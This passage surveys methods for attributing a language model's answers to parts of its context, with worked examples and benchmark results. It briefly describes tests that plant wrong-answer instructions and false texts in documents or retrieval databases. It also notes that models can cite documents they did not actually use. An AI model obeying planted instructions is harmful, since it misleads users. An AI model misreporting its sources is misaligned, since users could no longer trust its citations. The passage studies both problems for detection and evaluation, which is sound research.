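This is essentially LIME with sentences as features, except that it gives all the shortened contexts equal weight. The fit includes a LASSO penalty, proportional to the size of each sentence's weight, which keeps the explanation short by setting small weights to exactly zero.

HotpotQA includes a question about the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died before the release of "Apple". Suppose the context has three sentences. Sentence A identifies the member as Andrew Wood, sentence B links Wood to the band Malfunkshun, and sentence C names Mother Love Bone's home city. The probabilities below are invented.

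| Sentences present | Probability of "Malfunkshun" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| C | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| A | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| A, C | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B, C | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| A, B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A, B, C | 0.94 | 2.75 |

With all eight combinations and no penalty, each sentence's weight is the average log-odds when it is present minus the average when it is absent. The weights are 1.95 for A, 1.37 − (−3.42) = 4.79 for B and −0.10 for C. The penalty here moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.20, the final scores are 1.75 for A, 4.59 for B and 0 for C.

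These scores correctly show that the answer depends most on B, less on A, and hardly at all on C. But they don't show that A matters mainly in combination with B. Adding A raises the log-odds by 0.95 when B is absent and by 2.94 when B is present, and A's weight of 1.95 is roughly the average of the two. An interaction method such as SPEX could detect this dependence on B. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, a response about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences were mainly responsible, and their combined effect was close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model was enough.

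ContextCite used 32 runs for the 98-sentence Antarctica context, while leave-one-out would need about 98. The penalty lets ContextCite estimate more weights than it has runs, on the assumption that most weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this assumption on news summaries and Natural Questions. They found that only a few sentences changed a typical statement's probability by a factor of two or more when removed.

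Two measures were used to evaluate the scores. The top-$k$ drop is comprehensiveness for the $k$ highest-scoring sentences, measured in log-probability. In the example, removing B gives a top-1 drop of $\log 0.94 - \log 0.05 = 2.93$. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation, across random selections of sentences, between the sum of the selected sentences' scores and the answer's actual probability given that selection.

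ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity on three datasets, including HotpotQA. The tests used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. Attention weights came close to ContextCite for Llama but did badly for Phi.

Both measures favour ContextCite because it learns to predict the effect of removing sentences. The rank correlation also drops very little when the linear model misses an interaction between sentences. In the Malfunkshun example, the sums of the weights put the eight contexts in almost the right order even though the linear model ignores the link between A and B. The results are good evidence that ContextCite finds influential sentences, but weaker evidence that a linear model describes how the language model combines them.

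### Models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of a fixed answer, which many commercial models don't provide. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) avoids this requirement with MExGen, the system that Hong and Roth used for their attributions. MExGen has the model generate a new answer for each altered input, then measures how similar it is to the original answer. One measure compares embeddings of the two answers. Another uses an inference model to estimate whether the original answer entails the new one.

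If removing sentence B changes the answer from "Malfunkshun" to another band, the similarity falls and B gets a high score. But if the model becomes less confident and still writes "Malfunkshun", the text is the same and B scores zero. Each run also takes longer, because the model has to generate an answer instead of processing an existing one.

MExGen limits the number of model runs by scoring sentences first, then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. One version, C-LIME, fits a linear model as LIME does but changes only a few units at a time and uses a fixed number of runs per unit. At ten runs per unit, scoring every word in a passage of 20 sentences with 20 words each would take 4,000 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 200 runs, and a second round that scores the 40 words of the top two sentences along with the other 18 sentences takes 580, for a total of 780.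 However, an important word in a low-scoring sentence never gets its own score.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on SQuAD with a 770-million-parameter model that provided probabilities. They altered up to 20% of the input, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and measured the area under the curve of the fall in log-probability. C-LIME scored 61.2, leave-one-out 59.9, and the SHAP library's default method for text 59.4. C-LIME's advantage is small, and it runs the model several times as often as leave-one-out. The advantage was proportionally larger for a summarisation model, where the scores were 14.7, 14.1 and 10.7, in the same order.

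They recommend log-probabilities where available, because explanations based on log-probabilities did well on every measure in their summarisation test. However, 88 machine-learning practitioners who compared explanations of summaries thought the ones based on text similarity were more faithful.

### Searching a long context

A context of 20,000 words has too many passages to score each one accurately, so TracLLM looks only for the $K$ passages that contributed most to the answer. It divides the context into groups, scores each group as a whole, keeps the $K$ highest-scoring groups and splits each in half. It repeats the scoring, selection and splitting until every group contains one passage.

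With 200 passages and $K = 5$, the search starts with eight groups of 25. It keeps five and splits them into ten groups of 12 or 13, continuing this way for six rounds in total. This requires at most 58 group scores. If each score is a Shapley value estimated from five random orders, the search takes about 290 model runs, compared with about 1,000 for the same estimate on all 200 passages. The later rounds also use much shorter contexts.

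Wang and colleagues also average only the largest 20% or so of a group's contributions when they estimate a Shapley value. In the example, A adds almost nothing to the probability when it comes before B but 0.45 when it comes after, so an ordinary average would be below 0.45. They also run the search with several scoring methods and take each passage's highest score. Both changes make it easier to find a passage that matters only in combination with others, but the scores no longer add up to the output.

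They prove that the search finds every responsible passage if it uses exact Shapley values, $K$ is at least the number of responsible passages, and the answer either needs all of those passages or appears whenever at least one is present. Real contexts can fall between these last two cases. In the example, B alone gives the answer half the time.

Their main test used planted text. For MuSiQue, a multi-hop dataset whose documents average about 11,000 words, they inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a wrong answer. For HotpotQA, they added five false texts per question to the database that the system searches. The table shows what share of the passages selected by each method contained planted text, and how many seconds the method took per question with Llama-3.1-8B.

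| Method | MuSiQue precision | Seconds | HotpotQA precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite, 500 runs | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |

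TracLLM had the highest precision on both datasets, but giving the model one passage at a time was equally precise on MuSiQue and about 100 times as fast. This method works because each planted text could usually produce the wrong answer by itself. Leave-one-out fails for the same reason, since removing one copy leaves four others. The test therefore models an attack well but provides little evidence about questions that need two facts, where a search like TracLLM's should help most.

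### Scores without repeated runs

TokenShapley scores individual tokens without running the language model on altered contexts. It represents each token in the context by an embedding of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the context tokens whose preceding words are most similar to those before the answer token, and treats these context tokens as votes for what should come next. It then calculates how much each context token contributes to a correct vote.

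In the experiments, only the nearest token present determines the vote. Suppose the nearest is "Seattle" and the second nearest is "Malfunkshun", which matches the answer. If "Malfunkshun" is added first, the vote becomes correct, then becomes wrong again when "Seattle" is added. If "Seattle" is added first, the vote is wrong and adding "Malfunkshun" doesn't change it. Averaging each token's effect over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 for "Malfunkshun" and −0.5 for "Seattle". For this kind of voting, an algorithm can calculate exact Shapley values in time proportional to the length of the context.

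On QuoteSum, where people had marked the passage behind each key phrase, *TokenShapley* reports 92.5% accuracy for Llama-3, compared with 83.9% for a method based on similar internal representations. On Natural Questions, the five sentences it ranked highest had an F1 score of 0.417 against the labelled answer text, compared with 0.412 for ContextCite with 256 runs. But on news summaries, removing its top sentences lowered the log-probability of Llama-3's summary by only 1.01, compared with 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs.

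This pattern suggests that TokenShapley is better at finding text that supports an answer than text that caused it. A context token can get a positive score only if it is identical to the answer token. For the answer "Malfunkshun", sentence A would get no credit for identifying Andrew Wood, and an answer of "yes" or "no" might match nothing in the documents. The scores also describe the voting procedure, and the language model may not work the same way.

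AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, uses the model's own attention weights but learns which attention heads to trust. The score of a source $s$ is

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the tokens of $s$, averaged over the tokens of the statement. The training hides random parts of the context and adjusts the coefficients $\theta$ until the scores predict the effect on the statement's probability. This takes 2,000 examples with 32 runs each, or 64,000 runs in all.

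After training, AT2 scores an answer in less than half the time of one run of the model. Including training, it takes less total time than ContextCite at 32 runs per answer after about 2,000 answers. On four datasets and two models, AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite with many more runs, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average of all heads did badly. Training on a general set of instructions worked about as well as training on the task itself, so a user probably needs to train AT2 only once per model. The main restriction is that AT2 needs access to the model's internals.

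Others have tried to reduce the number of runs without training. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many runs are enough to guarantee an approximation of all the leave-one-out scores at once, assuming the model's behaviour is stable. Even exact leave-one-out scores would miss the duplicated texts in Wang and colleagues' test.

### Answers that follow long reasoning

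Many models now write intermediate steps before they answer, which complicates statement-level attribution. Suppose the model first writes "The member who died was Andrew Wood" and then "His former band was Malfunkshun". To explain the second statement, ContextCite keeps the first one fixed, so the name is available even when sentence A is missing. Sentence A therefore gets little credit for an answer that depended on it.

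*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, which traces an answer to the documents by passing credit back through the model's intermediate steps. An ordinary attribution method first scores how much each part of the preceding text, including earlier generated sentences, contributed to each generated sentence. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1 for each generated sentence.

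Suppose the scores for the first step are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and those for the second step are 0.6 for the first step and 0.4 for B. Standard context attribution would discard the 0.6, because the first step isn't part of the prompt, and report only B. CAGE divides the 0.6 among the sources of the first step:

$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54, \qquad \text{B: } 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.46.$$

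For longer chains, let $M$ be the table of all these direct scores, with a row for each sentence and zeros in the rows of the prompt. The total influence is the sum over paths of every length:

$$M + M^2 + M^3 + \dots = M(I-M)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This takes almost no computation. The cost lies in the direct scores, and with leave-one-out that means about one run for every sentence in the prompt and the response.

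Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on small Llama and Qwen models. One task used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured the proportion of relevant sentences that received roughly an equal share of the credit. For Qwen 3 4B with leave-one-out scores, CAGE raised this proportion from 19% to 44%. It improved the result in 17 of 20 comparisons. Their main results also included 80 deletion tests on arithmetic, multi-hop questions and listing facts. CAGE did better in all of them, by an average of 11% to 16%.

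These results strongly support including the intermediate steps. But because every sentence's scores must add up to 1, CAGE can't show that a step came from the model's own knowledge. If the name Andrew Wood had come from the model's training, the graph would still divide the credit for that step among the sentences of the prompt. Dropping negative scores also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely, although Walker and Ewetz found that keeping those scores made the results worse.

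AT2 can also trace a final answer to the reasoning that led to it. In one experiment, it scored both the documents and the "thoughts" of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, and again matched methods that need many runs. It scores each thought directly, without tracing it back to the documents.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, model the effects of each reasoning step on the later ones. Their method, AttriCoT, needs a number of runs proportional to the number of steps. On five datasets and four reasoning models, removing the steps it ranked highest affected the output more than removing those chosen by other methods. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends this kind of tracing to agents, whose conversations can run over many turns. All of these methods trace influence only through the written text, so they can't show intermediate reasoning that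 the model did without writing it down.

### Citations that the model writes itself

In AI search tools, the model often writes the citations itself, putting a document number after each statement. This requires no extra runs of the model. But these citations are generated text, and the model can write a statement first and then pick a plausible document to cite. Researchers usually judge the citations by whether the cited text supports the statement, so a model can score well by citing documents it didn't use. Planted instructions can also cause wrong citations, which helps to explain the low precision on MuSiQue in Wang and colleagues' test.

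*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether a model's citations identify the information that influenced its answer. A model receives a question with outside information, reasons about it, and ends with a line that lists what it relied on. This line can leave out information that influenced the answer (an omission) or name information that didn't (a false attribution). The study trains reasoning models to make fewer of these errors. The errors matter because users in this setting see the answer and the final line but not the reasoning.

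*SelfCite* (2025) uses the effect of removing text to train a model's citations. If $E$ is the cited text and $C \setminus E$ is the rest of the context, the reward is

$$\log p(r \mid E, q) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E, q).$$

This reward is high if the cited text alone is enough to produce the statement and the remaining text is not, so it combines sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the Malfunkshun example, citing B alone gives a reward of $\log(0.50/0.05) = 2.30$, while citing A and B gives $\log(0.95/0.02) = 3.86$. Citing all three sentences gives 3.85, so the reward does little to discourage unnecessary citations. Scoring each candidate citation takes two extra runs during training, but the trained model can cite without extra runs.

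*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) introduces LoDIT, a method that takes citations from the model's token scores (logits) instead of its text. LoDIT marks each document with a rare token such as "AA" or "BB". As the model writes each word of the answer, LoDIT reads the logits of these identifiers, which the model never writes. It cites a document for a sentence if that document's logit is above a threshold for more than 75% of the sentence's tokens.

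The logits aren't reliable without training, so Albarede and colleagues fine-tune the model to give high values to the correct documents. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, LoDIT scored 82.7 for well-supported citations, compared with 84.5 for the same model trained to write its citations. LoDIT did much better on open-ended questions (53.3 compared with 39.9) and worse on questions with lists of answers (41.9 compared with 51.1).

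Albarede and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the document is in the context, it supports the statement, and the model relied on it to write the statement. But the training labels for their method, LoDIT, come from existing citations, and their citation score measures only the first two. LoDIT may therefore have learned to predict which documents an annotator would cite. SelfCite's reward at least depends on how the model responds when the cited text is missing.

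Researchers can also use attribution scores to check citations after the model has written them. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compares ways to detect cited passages that the model didn't need. Measuring how the context changes the prediction at the disputed token gave an average AUC of 0.79 over six models, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring the same change over the whole sentence gave 0.67 to 0.70, and methods that score whole passages, including leave-one-out, gave 0.59 to 0.67. Averaging over a sentence probably dilutes the effect of the few words that depend on the document.

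## Do these explanations find the true source when it is known?

Tests that remove text tend to favour attribution methods that also remove text. A more direct test requires cases where the source of the answer is already known. Sun and colleagues create such cases with documents that contradict what a language model learned in training (its parametric knowledge). For example, if a model has learned that Newport County's headquarters are in Newport, it can answer "Ankara" only because of a made-up article, so a good explanation should highlight that article.

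### The gold-standard test

The test has four set-ups.

| Set-up | Documents in the prompt | Competing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | One that contradicts the model's own answer | Ankara (document), Newport (memory) |
| Irrelevant | One about another subject, a wrestling company | Santiago (document), Newport (memory) |
| Double-conflicting | Two that contradict the model and each other | Ankara (first), Calgary (second) |
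| Mixed | One irrelevant and one conflicting | Santiago (first), Ankara (second) |

Sun and colleagues also run the two-document set-ups with the order reversed. They discard any item whose document contains the model's own answer, but this filter seems imperfect. The Ankara article in their example describes the club as "based in Newport, Wales", so an answer of "Newport" might not come from memory.

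The questions come from four datasets. World Capital and CounterFact use single sentences, such as "The capital of Algeria is Sukhumi." Fakepedia and ConflictQA use longer passages, with average lengths of 705 and 593 in the conflicting set-up. These lengths are apparently in characters, since the World Capital sentences average 38, so even the longer passages are only about a paragraph.

Sun and colleagues use five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, namely GPT2-XL, two Pythia models and two Qwen2.5 models. They compare occlusion, integrated gradients, attention weights from one head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. Integrated gradients may be at a disadvantage because they calculate it with ten steps, while Sundararajan and colleagues give 20 to 300 as typical.

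They test whether each explanation reveals three things: whether the model used the document or its memory, which of two documents it used, and which token the answer came from. For the first, they compare the examples answered from the document, $D_C$, with those answered from memory, $D_M$:

$$\Delta\text{Rank} = \text{Rank}(c, D_M) - \text{Rank}(c, D_C).$$

Here $\text{Rank}(c, D)$ is the average rank of the document's tokens among the five highest-scoring tokens. Rank 1 is the most important, so a positive difference means the document's tokens rank higher when the model used the document. They also measure how much the top five scores $X$ reduce uncertainty about the source $Y$, using $I(Y;X)/H(Y)$. This is 0 if the scores give no information about the source and 1 if they determine it completely.

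For two documents, they make similar comparisons and also check whether the used document ranks above the other within each example. For the token, they average the reciprocal of its rank, so a token ranked fourth scores 0.25.

### How MechLight works

MechLight first picks one attention head from the whole model, then uses that head's attention weights as the explanation.

In a transformer, each head adds a vector to a running total, which the model finally converts into a logit for every token. Let $r^{(\ell,h)}$ be the vector that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ adds when the model produces its answer, and let $W_a$ be the weights that convert the total into the logit of token $a$. The head's direct contribution to that logit, and its score, are

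$$\text{logit}^{(\ell,h)}(a) = \langle W_a, r^{(\ell,h)}\rangle, \qquad S_c^{(\ell,h)} = \text{logit}^{(\ell,h)}(\text{Ans}_c) - \text{logit}^{(\ell,h)}(\text{Ans}_m),$$

where $\text{Ans}_c$ is the document's answer and $\text{Ans}_m$ the one from memory. Suppose one head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Ankara" and 0.5 to that of "Newport", while another adds 0.2 and 1.7. Their scores are 2.5 and −1.5.

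MechLight picks the head with the highest $S_c$ if the model answered from the document, and the head with the highest $S_m = -S_c$ if the model answered from memory. With two documents, MechLight contrasts their answers in the same way.

In the second stage, the score of each input token is the attention that the chosen head $(\ell^*,h^*)$ gives it at the moment of answering:

$$a_i = A^{(\ell^*,h^*)}_{\text{gen},i}.$$

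Using a single head's attention weights as an explanation is fast, but later layers can cancel what the head contributes, and a token with a large attention weight may not have caused the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also acknowledges that a single head may not capture everything relevant to the decision.

### What the methods found

No method reliably showed whether an answer came from the document or from the model's memory. In the conflicting set-up, the top five scores from occlusion typically removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the source, and those from MechLight about 16.5%. Integrated gradients and attention removed only about 9%, and their rank differences were close to zero and often negative. Occlusion's results also varied greatly between models and datasets. All four methods did better when the document was irrelevant,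 and in that case MechLight did better than occlusion.

MechLight was best at identifying which of two documents the model had used. It removed 24.9% of the uncertainty, compared with 17.9% for occlusion. The table shows how well the methods found the answer token in examples where the model answered from a document.

| Method | Reciprocal rank, one conflicting document | Reciprocal rank, two documents |
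|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 (median) | 0.526 (mean) |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 (median) | 0.436 (mean) |
| Occlusion | 0.175 (median) | Not given |
| Attention | 0.147 (mean) | 0.162 (mean) |

Integrated gradients is fairly good at finding the answer token, but it barely distinguishes whether the model got the answer from the document or from memory. It may highlight "Ankara" in the document whether or not the model used that word to answer.

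Sun and colleagues take a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.345 to mean that the answer token is often in the top three, but a method would also get this score if it ranked the token first in a third of examples and very low in the rest. The score expected by chance also depends on the length of the prompt. A World Capital prompt has roughly 20 tokens, and ranking them at random gives an expected reciprocal rank of 0.18, so occlusion's 0.175 would be no better than guessing there. In a prompt of 150 tokens, a random ranking would score only 0.04.

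On ConflictQA, all the methods often failed to rank the answer token in the top ten. Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset to see what the methods highlighted instead. In about a third of the failures with short documents, the methods highlighted punctuation or words such as "the". In many of the failures with long documents, they highlighted names or descriptions near the answer. In between a quarter and a half of the failures, depending on the dataset, they highlighted mainly the question.

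Some of these may not be real failures, because the test counts only the answer token as correct. The model has to connect "Newport County" in the question with "Newport County" in the article before it can answer "Ankara", so those words may matter as much as the answer itself.

A program would do almost perfectly on all three questions if it just highlighted whichever word in the documents matched the answer, without examining the model. Failing this test is therefore good evidence against an explanation method, but passing it is weaker evidence for it.

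### The source label in MechLight's calculation

MechLight also has an advantage in the first two comparisons, because it chooses its head according to the source the model used. Suppose one head gives 60% of its attention to the document on every input, and another gives 10%. If MechLight uses the first head for document answers and the second for memory answers, its scores will separate the two groups perfectly, even though neither head behaves differently between them. The separation comes entirely from the choice of head.

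Occlusion and integrated gradients also explain the answer the model gave, but they apply the same calculation to every example and don't use the competing answer. MechLight searches every layer, while the attention method uses only the last one. The comparison therefore doesn't show which of these differences makes MechLight better.

The advantage can't be very large, since MechLight still removed less uncertainty than occlusion in the conflicting set-up. The token results are less affected because they include only answers that came from a document. Even there, a head that raises "Ankara" over "Newport" probably does so by copying the word it attends to, so its attention is likely to fall on the right token. In ordinary use, someone would also have to supply the competing answer, which is often unknown.

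### Opposite position biases

On the longer documents, the methods made opposite mistakes about which of two documents the model had used. Occlusion and integrated gradients tended to favour the second document, which is closer to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the first. Each method often failed when the answer came from the other document. Swapping the documents didn't change this, so position explains the mistakes better than content does.

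At least some of the bias must come from the methods, because opposite biases on the same model can't both describe its behaviour. The models may also contribute, since language models can be sensitive to where information appears in a prompt, and the biases were strongest for the Pythia models.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on randomly labelled sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order. No position was informative, so over many examples each position should have been the most important about equally often.

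That didn't happen with any of the six attribution methods. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the first position, while integrated gradients were spread more evenly across positions but favoured full stops over commas. The patterns also differed between copies of a model trained with different random seeds. On a real task, detecting whether a sentence describes a cause and its effect, BERT's explanations mostly favoured the end of the text.

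Kamp and colleagues conclude that the bias can come from the method, the model or the seed. A model trained on random labels could develop an arbitrary preference for the first token, and a correct explanation would show it. The clearest evidence of bias in the explanations themselves is therefore the difference between methods applied to the same model. The method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which suggests that users should be suspicious of a method that disagrees with the rest.

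### Do the usual faithfulness scores predict success?

Sun and colleagues also calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for two models and two datasets in the conflicting and double-conflicting set-ups. The table shows how often each method came first in these eight comparisons.

| Method | Best comprehensiveness | Best sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 1 |
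| Attention | 3 | 0 |
| MechLight | 0 | 4 |

MechLight, the best method overall in the main test, came third or last on comprehensiveness every time, while attention, one of the worst in the main test, came first three times. Sufficiency agrees better with the main results, but some of the differences between methods are tiny. In one comparison, MechLight scored 2,283.02 and integrated gradients scored 2,283.39.

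The paper interprets these scores in two incompatible ways. For the choice between document and memory, it calls the poor results of integrated gradients and attention surprising because both score high on faithfulness. For the choice between two documents, it treats the success of occlusion and MechLight as confirming a potential link between faithfulness and usefulness, but the scores don't support a general link.

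The scores are also hard to interpret. The paper defines them as differences in the answer's log-probability, but they range from about 96 to 2,500, which is implausibly large for a short answer. At most, they can rank the methods within each comparison.

### When the model already knows the answer

In most real uses, the documents agree with what the model learned, so removing one changes little, just as removing one of two identical documents would. The following three cases use invented probabilities and assume that passage A states the answer.

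| Other source of the fact | Probability of the answer with A | Without A | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.02 | 3.86 |
| Passage B says the same | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| The model learned it in training | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

In the last two cases, A gets a score near zero whether or not the model relied on it. Shapley values can help when the other source is a passage. If the model also gives 0.95 with B alone and gives 0.02 without either passage, A and B each score 1.94. Shapley values can't help in the same way when the other source is training knowledge, because nobody can remove that knowledge from the model to see what A would contribute alone.

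Duplicated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed G-Tex, examined questions about long documents with charts and tables. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the questions required a fact that also appeared outside the marked location. For each model, they took the correctly answered questions with such copies and tested it on them again with evidence hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 94% of these questions correctly when they hid only the marked location, and 53% when they hid every known copy.

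Three smaller models showed the same pattern. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large. As Yuan and colleagues point out, hiding every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact but can't show which copy the model used.

To study knowledge from training, Trinh and colleagues deliberately added it by fine-tuning three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on cybersecurity texts. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions answered without any documents from 42.2% to 76.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 53.8% to 96.8%, so the models had clearly learned from the texts. Each of the 1,987 questions came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts left out of fine-tuning.

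They compared ContextCite, TokenShapley, TracLLM and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out. They first checked whether the top-ranked passages helped the original model answer correctly. Let $\text{Acc}$ be accuracy with the full context, no context, only the top passages, or everything except the top passages. Then

$$\text{Util} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{RmI} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad \text{BCS} = \sqrt{\text{Util} \cdot \text{RmI}}.$$

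The first value measures whether the top passages are enough, and the second whether they are needed. For the original Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top passage alone provided 57% of the benefit of the full context, but removing it reduced that benefit by only 7%. The other passages apparently contained much of the same information.

The second measure, CAC, compares each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top ranks. A value of 1 means identical rankings. The third, APS, combines the two:

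$$\text{APS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{BCS} \cdot \text{CAC}}{\text{BCS} + \text{CAC}}.$$

CAC ranged from only 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would score about 0.32, so some rankings agreed little more than by chance. TracLLM had the best average APS, mainly because it found useful passages, but its rankings were among the least stable. After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell, while those from TokenShapley, which doesn't remove text, changed only slightly.

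Trinh and colleagues treat stable rankings as a sign of a good method, because a passage still supports the answer after the model has learned the answer. That makes sense for finding supporting text, but if the goal is to find what caused the answer, the scores should change, since a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage. Comparing the results with those of a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would help show how much of the change is due to the new knowledge rather than noise.

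Their last measure is how often a method correctly labels a passage as new or already learned. For each method, they treated passages with high scores as new and those with low scores as learned. The best result was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is good evidence that attribution scores don't identify what was in the training data. It is weaker evidence about what the models used, because a model can still rely on a passage it reads even if it has already learned it.

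*Cited but Unused* tests more directly whether a model uses the retrieved passages. It replaces a date or another number in the passages with a false one and asks the question again. If the model repeats the original value, the paper counts the answer as coming from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear result, depending on the model.

For Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUC of 0.507 for separating the two sources, and leave-one-out had 0.541, both close to chance. Even the best method, which uses only the disputed token, mostly detects whether the model can give the value without any passages. Qwen2.5-7B could do this for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them. The method's AUC was only 0.651 on the 220 claims, compared with 0.812 on claims where the model couldn't give the value without passages.

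The labels also depend on which false value is used. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were moved by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they were moved by 120 to 200 years. The model may therefore use a believable passage but reject an absurd version of it and answer from memory. Its answer to the original passage would then be wrongly labeled as coming from memory.

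### Cases without a known source

All tests that use contradictions have this limitation, because a model may treat a document that contradicts its knowledge differently from one that agrees with it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid contradictions by making only one source available. If the model already knows a name, they delete it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know the name, they leave it in.

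Small classifiers trained on the model's internal representations could tell whether an answer came from memory or the prompt, with F1 scores of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of this result. The method doesn't identify which passage or word the answer came from. When the passage and the model's memory both contain the answer, there is still no correct label to test the method against. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) also looks for internal signs that a model was trained on a text, and states that its method can't certify which source a particular answer used.

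Multi-hop answers have no single source. For the answer "Malfunkshun", replacing the band's name would show that the model used the sentence about the band. It would not show whether the model also used the sentence that identifies Andrew Wood or had already learned in training who had died. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing all the necessary documents, as a group, with the unused ones, but someone would first have to establish which documents the model needed.

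The true source is harder to identify for long answers, because each sentence can have a different source and may not repeat any phrase from it. Sun and colleagues propose using an inference model or another language model to match each sentence to the document that best supports it. This would identify supporting text, which may not be the text that the answering model used.
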